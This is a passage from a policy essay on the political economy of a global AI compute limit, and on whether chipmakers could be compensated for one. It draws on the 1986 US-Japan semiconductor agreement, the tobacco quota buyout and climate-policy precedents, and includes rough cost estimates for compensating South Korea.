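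The theory also predicts that political power follows wealth. A policy that lowers the value of oil fields leaves their owners with less money for lobbying and gives governments less reason to protect them, so the next policy is easier to pass. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, each year of the AI boom makes chipmakers richer and more important to government revenue, which suggests that a limit gets harder to negotiate the longer governments wait.

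Norway fits poorly with a theory based on assets, since it exports a lot of oil but is relatively favorable to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues point to its political culture and to the sovereign wealth fund where it has invested its oil income. A chip-producing country could likewise invest its windfall in other industries abroad to depend less on future chip sales.

Other scholars dispute how much assets explain. E-International Relations' *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, a reply to the article, finds the argument inspiring but limited. Some researchers prefer to start from location, because owners of the same kind of asset may suffer very different harm from warming and may not be equally able to move. A focus on threatened assets is also harder to apply to AI. Insurers can already count their losses from storms and floods, whereas the catastrophe that supporters of a compute limit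 fear, which would also harm chipmakers, has not happened.

Compensation has a poor record in climate policy. Oil exporters have asked for help with lost income since the climate convention of 1992 and have received very little. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's expected value. It had received only about $13 million when it abandoned the plan in 2013. Colgan and colleagues note that large payments between countries are difficult to arrange, and that polluters have reason to refuse an offer if they expect a better one later. In *Existential Politics* (2025), Green puts more weight on using tax, finance and trade rules to constrain fossil fuel owners and create more owners of green assets.

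Oil exporters often agree to sell less oil. Members of OPEC, their cartel, set production quotas because scarcity raises the price and they keep the extra money. Most climate policies instead reduce demand for oil, which lowers the price. Chipmakers would have the same reason to prefer a limit on chip output to a limit on what AI companies may buy.

### Price floors for Japanese memory

Japanese companies' share of the DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986. When computer sales dipped in 1985, the memory market shrank by 60%, and all but two American DRAM sellers left the business. Micron, one of the two, accused its Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, and the US government prepared to impose duties on their chips.

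The 1986 *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* suspended the dumping cases and committed the Japanese government to monitoring costs and export prices. Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no direct control over prices, so it pressed companies to make fewer chips. In February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in output.

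Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, explains that Japanese chip producers preferred export restraint to duties because they would keep the money from higher US prices. Duties would also raise prices, but the money would go to the US Treasury. The producers still felt that MITI, Japan's trade ministry, had abandoned them, and many evaded its guidance at first. Chips became so much cheaper in Asia than in the United States that smugglers reportedly drove them across the border from Canada and Mexico. Compliance improved after President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in April 1987.

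Higher prices made the restraint very profitable. The price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. Japanese companies reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 from the next generation of chips alone. Irwin cites a rough estimate that foreign producers gained $835 million from the agreement and American producers gained $260 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. By those figures, the net loss was about $105 million, and most of the gains went to the companies the United States had accused.

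Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, also finds that the agreement harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The price floor guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90% of them Japanese. It didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

It is harder to say how much of the price rise the agreement caused. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in computer sales, together with the cuts in output. The same kind of price floor applied to EPROM, another type of memory, but its price did not jump, probably because American companies had stayed in that market and Japanese producers had less power over it. That suggests a price floor is much more valuable to producers who already dominate a market, as SK hynix and Samsung do in HBM.

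American computer companies opposed the price floors, formed their own lobby in 1989, and got the floors removed in 1991. Higher prices also helped Samsung and two other Korean companies enter the market, since the agreement didn't cover them, and this contributed to the early growth of South Korea's memory industry.

### Buying out the tobacco growers

From 1938 to 2004 the US government limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, which kept the price high. A quota was a right to sell a certain weight of tobacco, and many owners had retired and rented theirs to active farmers. By the late 1990s demand was falling and buyers were switching to cheaper foreign tobacco. The government cut quotas by roughly half in the eight years before the 2004 buyout ended them.

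In 2004 Congress abolished the tobacco quotas and paid their owners $7 for every pound they had held in 2002. Active growers received $3 a pound. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) counts about 437,000 owners and 57,000 growers, many of whom were in both groups. The payments came to $9.6 billion over ten years, and the average owner received about $15,000. Tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the payments through a charge based on their share of American sales.

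The tobacco quota buyout shows that a government can pay a politically protected group to give up a valuable right, but it is an odd precedent for a compute limit because it removed a limit on production. Prices fell, and the number of farms growing the two main types of tobacco dropped from about 50,000 in 2004 to 15,500 in 2007, according to *Removal of Government Controls Opens Peanut and Tobacco Sectors to Market Forces* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009). *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2004) attributes the buyout proposal's momentum partly to a presidential commission's endorsement.

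Orden (2006), an agricultural economist, thinks several conditions made the tobacco quota buyout possible. The quotas were already losing value, so many growers wanted a change. Quotas were also easier to buy out than the protection that American sugar producers kept, because they were more clearly defined. And an earlier legal settlement had set a precedent for making cigarette companies pay, so taxpayers didn't have to.

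Orden calculates that the payment to tobacco quota owners was worth $5.68 a pound as a lump sum, more than double what quotas had sold for on the private market. Pasour (2005), in *The Tobacco-Quota Buyout*, objects to paying anything to people who had benefited from a government-enforced cartel. Brown, Rucker and Thurman (2007), in *The End of the Federal Tobacco Program*, ask whether the payments were appropriate under different views of the damage. A similar buyout for Samsung would raise the same question, because its shareholders would be asking the public to pay for profits they had only recently begun to earn in a boom.

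### Which conditions could AI chips meet?

| | CFCs | Oil | Memory, 1986 | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute product | Yes, at higher prices | Few for most exporters | Not needed | Other crops |
| Share in higher prices | Yes, until Congress taxed it | From OPEC quotas, not from climate policy | Yes | No, prices fell |
| Payment | Mainly to developing countries | Very little | None | $9.6 billion |
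| Time to adjust | More than a decade | Often decades | Very little | Payments spread over ten years |
| Rules that bind competitors | Yes | Only in part | Not Korean companies | The limit ended |

In all three agreements, producers' incomes had also fallen before they signed. CFCs were barely profitable, memory makers had just been through a severe slump, and tobacco quotas were shrinking. South Korea's chipmakers are in the opposite position in 2026. A slump like the one the Bank of Korea fears for 2028 might make them more willing to accept a limit, particularly one that raised prices. But governments would then have less money for compensation, and if AI investment was already falling, a limit might seem less urgent.

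For producers, ordinary chips are a weaker substitute for AI chips than DuPont's new coolants were for CFCs. DuPont expected its new coolants to sell for more than CFCs, whereas switching capacity from HBM to laptop memory lowers the price of laptop memory. Exempting ordinary computing from limits would at least protect the market that remains. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would mostly exempt small-scale and non-AI computing.

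An accelerator with built-in monitoring would be a closer equivalent to the new coolants, because it would have a market only if there were a limit. If a treaty required such chips, TSMC and the memory makers might support the treaty for the same reason as DuPont. They might also oppose any cheaper form of monitoring that worked on existing chips, much as Chemours opposed competing coolants.

A limit on chip output could give producers a share in higher prices, as the 1986 agreement did. AI companies would resist such a limit, and they could organize faster than the computer makers of the 1980s, who took about three years, because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Governments might also take part of the windfall, as Congress did with CFCs, and the more they took, the less reason producers would have to consent.

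**Time to adjust.** DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while American officials wanted ten. A chipmaker could adjust much faster by planning no new factories and letting its machines wear out. But if compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, even a three-year delay would let the world's stock grow about 36-fold. Customers would probably also rush to buy chips before the deadline, as Chinese companies did with lithography machines before the 2023 rules.

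Governments could instead start at once with a loose limit and tighten it on a published schedule. For example, they might allow installed compute to grow by 150% in the first year, 100% in the second and 50% in the third. The stock would be 7.5 times as large after three years. Chipmakers would know early that they needed fewer new factories, but ASML would start losing orders as soon as chipmakers believed the schedule.

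**Rules for competitors.** American toolmakers campaigned for months in 2024 against new restrictions that would leave ASML and Tokyo Electron freer to sell to China, according to Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024). ASML could make the same complaint about US policy. After the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis asked why Europeans should give up selling lithography machines there.

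Among allies, a rule that applied to every competitor would be fairly easy to check. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The difficulty is China, where SMIC is developing a five-nanometer process that could supply Huawei with near-frontier accelerators at scale, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). If China stayed outside a limit, SMIC and CXMT could gain as the Korean companies did after 1986. The Montreal Protocol reduced this risk by restricting trade with countries that didn't join, but that threat would be weak against a country that made its own chips and had enough customers at home.

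### How much would compensation cost?

No published proposal appears to offer chip producers compensation or guaranteed purchases in return for a compute limit. Scher and colleagues would at least let chip production continue, but would consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring proved impossible.

Past payments, such as those from the Multilateral Fund, are small compared with the chip industry. According to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, it had paid out $3.90 billion by 2025, after more than three decades. South Korea's chip exports in November 2026 alone were worth $62.98 billion, about 16 times as much. The Fund's budget has grown, but it is still only $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

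That comparison makes compensation look less affordable than it is. A chipmaker that sells less also buys fewer materials, and it can use some of its factories and engineers for other products. Its loss is therefore the difference between its profit without the limit and its profit with it. A government would count lost value added, which also includes wages, minus what the same workers and factories could earn elsewhere. The Fund's payments were small partly because good substitutes existed, so factories mostly needed help with the cost of switching.

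Suppose a limit reduced the volume of South Korea's chip exports by 20% for a year, with prices unchanged.

| Measure | Loss in one year |
|---|---|
| Exports, at November's rate of about $756 billion a year | $151 billion |
| Value added, at 59% of output as in 2024 | $89 billion |
| Value added after other work replaces half of it | $45 billion |

The last figure is about 2.4% of South Korea's GDP. If the limit instead reduced prices by 20% and left volumes unchanged, exports would fall by the same $151 billion, but nearly all of it would be lost income because production costs would stay the same. The same fall in exports could therefore justify a payment of $45 billion or more than three times that, depending on whether volumes or prices fell.

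Even $45 billion a year is more than Anthropic currently spends on compute, so a levy on AI developers could cover it only if all the large ones paid. Governments could follow the tobacco model and charge each company according to its share of AI sales or compute. They could also raise money by selling permits under the limit. If a limit on output raised chip prices, less public money would be needed, because chip buyers would already be compensating producers.

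A purchase guarantee might cost less than a fixed payment, since governments would pay only if demand fell short. Suppose a treaty guaranteed sales of 80 million HBM stacks a year and AI companies bought 60 million. If each stack sold for $500 and cost $200 to make, buying the other 20 million would cost governments $10 billion and leave them with chips that the treaty was meant to keep off the market. Paying producers only for their lost profit would cost $6 billion, and nobody would have to make the extra stacks. But SK hynix's suppliers would still lose their orders, and its factories might still cut jobs, so the government would need a separate program for the suppliers and workers.

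### Do payments reward expansion before a limit?

If chipmakers expect compensation for every factory that a limit leaves idle, they have a reason to build more factories before it takes effect. In the 2000s, a United Nations carbon market created a similar incentive by giving chemical plants credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. The credits were worth far more than destroying the gas cost. Some plants produced more of the gas when they could earn credits and less when they couldn't, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

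The tobacco buyout paid for quotas that people had held in 2002, two years before the law passed, so nobody could get a larger payment by planting extra tobacco in 2004. But Dohlman and colleagues suspect that many farmers put off retirement to collect a separate payment for active growers.

An early reference date would be much more contentious for chips because sales have grown so fast. South Korea's chip exports ran at an annual rate of about $207 billion in November 2025 and $756 billion a year later. Basing payments on the first figure might leave producers with almost nothing, while using the second would mean treating a month of record prices as normal. An average over several years would be a reasonable compromise, as long as governments chose the years before the talks began.

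A promise of compensation may do little to encourage extra building during a boom, because chipmakers are already expanding as fast as they can and ASML can't supply all the machines they want. It would matter more in a slump, when a company that would otherwise cancel a half-built factory might finish it to qualify for payment.

The European Union's 2006 sugar reform rewarded early closure. According to Orden, processors could receive up to €730 per ton of production quota if they dismantled a plant in the first two years, and less if they waited. A temporary levy on plants that stayed open covered most of the cost. A similar scheme could pay chipmakers to cancel factories or retire HBM equipment, with the payment falling every year. The falling payments would weaken the incentive to hold out for a better offer, as long as chipmakers believed that governments would keep to the schedule.

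Governments might not believe a chipmaker's promise to accept a compute limit in return for compensation. In 1996 Congress replaced some American farm subsidies with fixed payments, which gave farmers a windfall in a year of high prices. When prices fell, Congress quickly gave them more money. A chipmaker could likewise accept compensation, wait for a slump and then ask for further payments or an end to the limit. Governments could reduce that risk by paying annually and stopping if the company or its own government broke the agreement.
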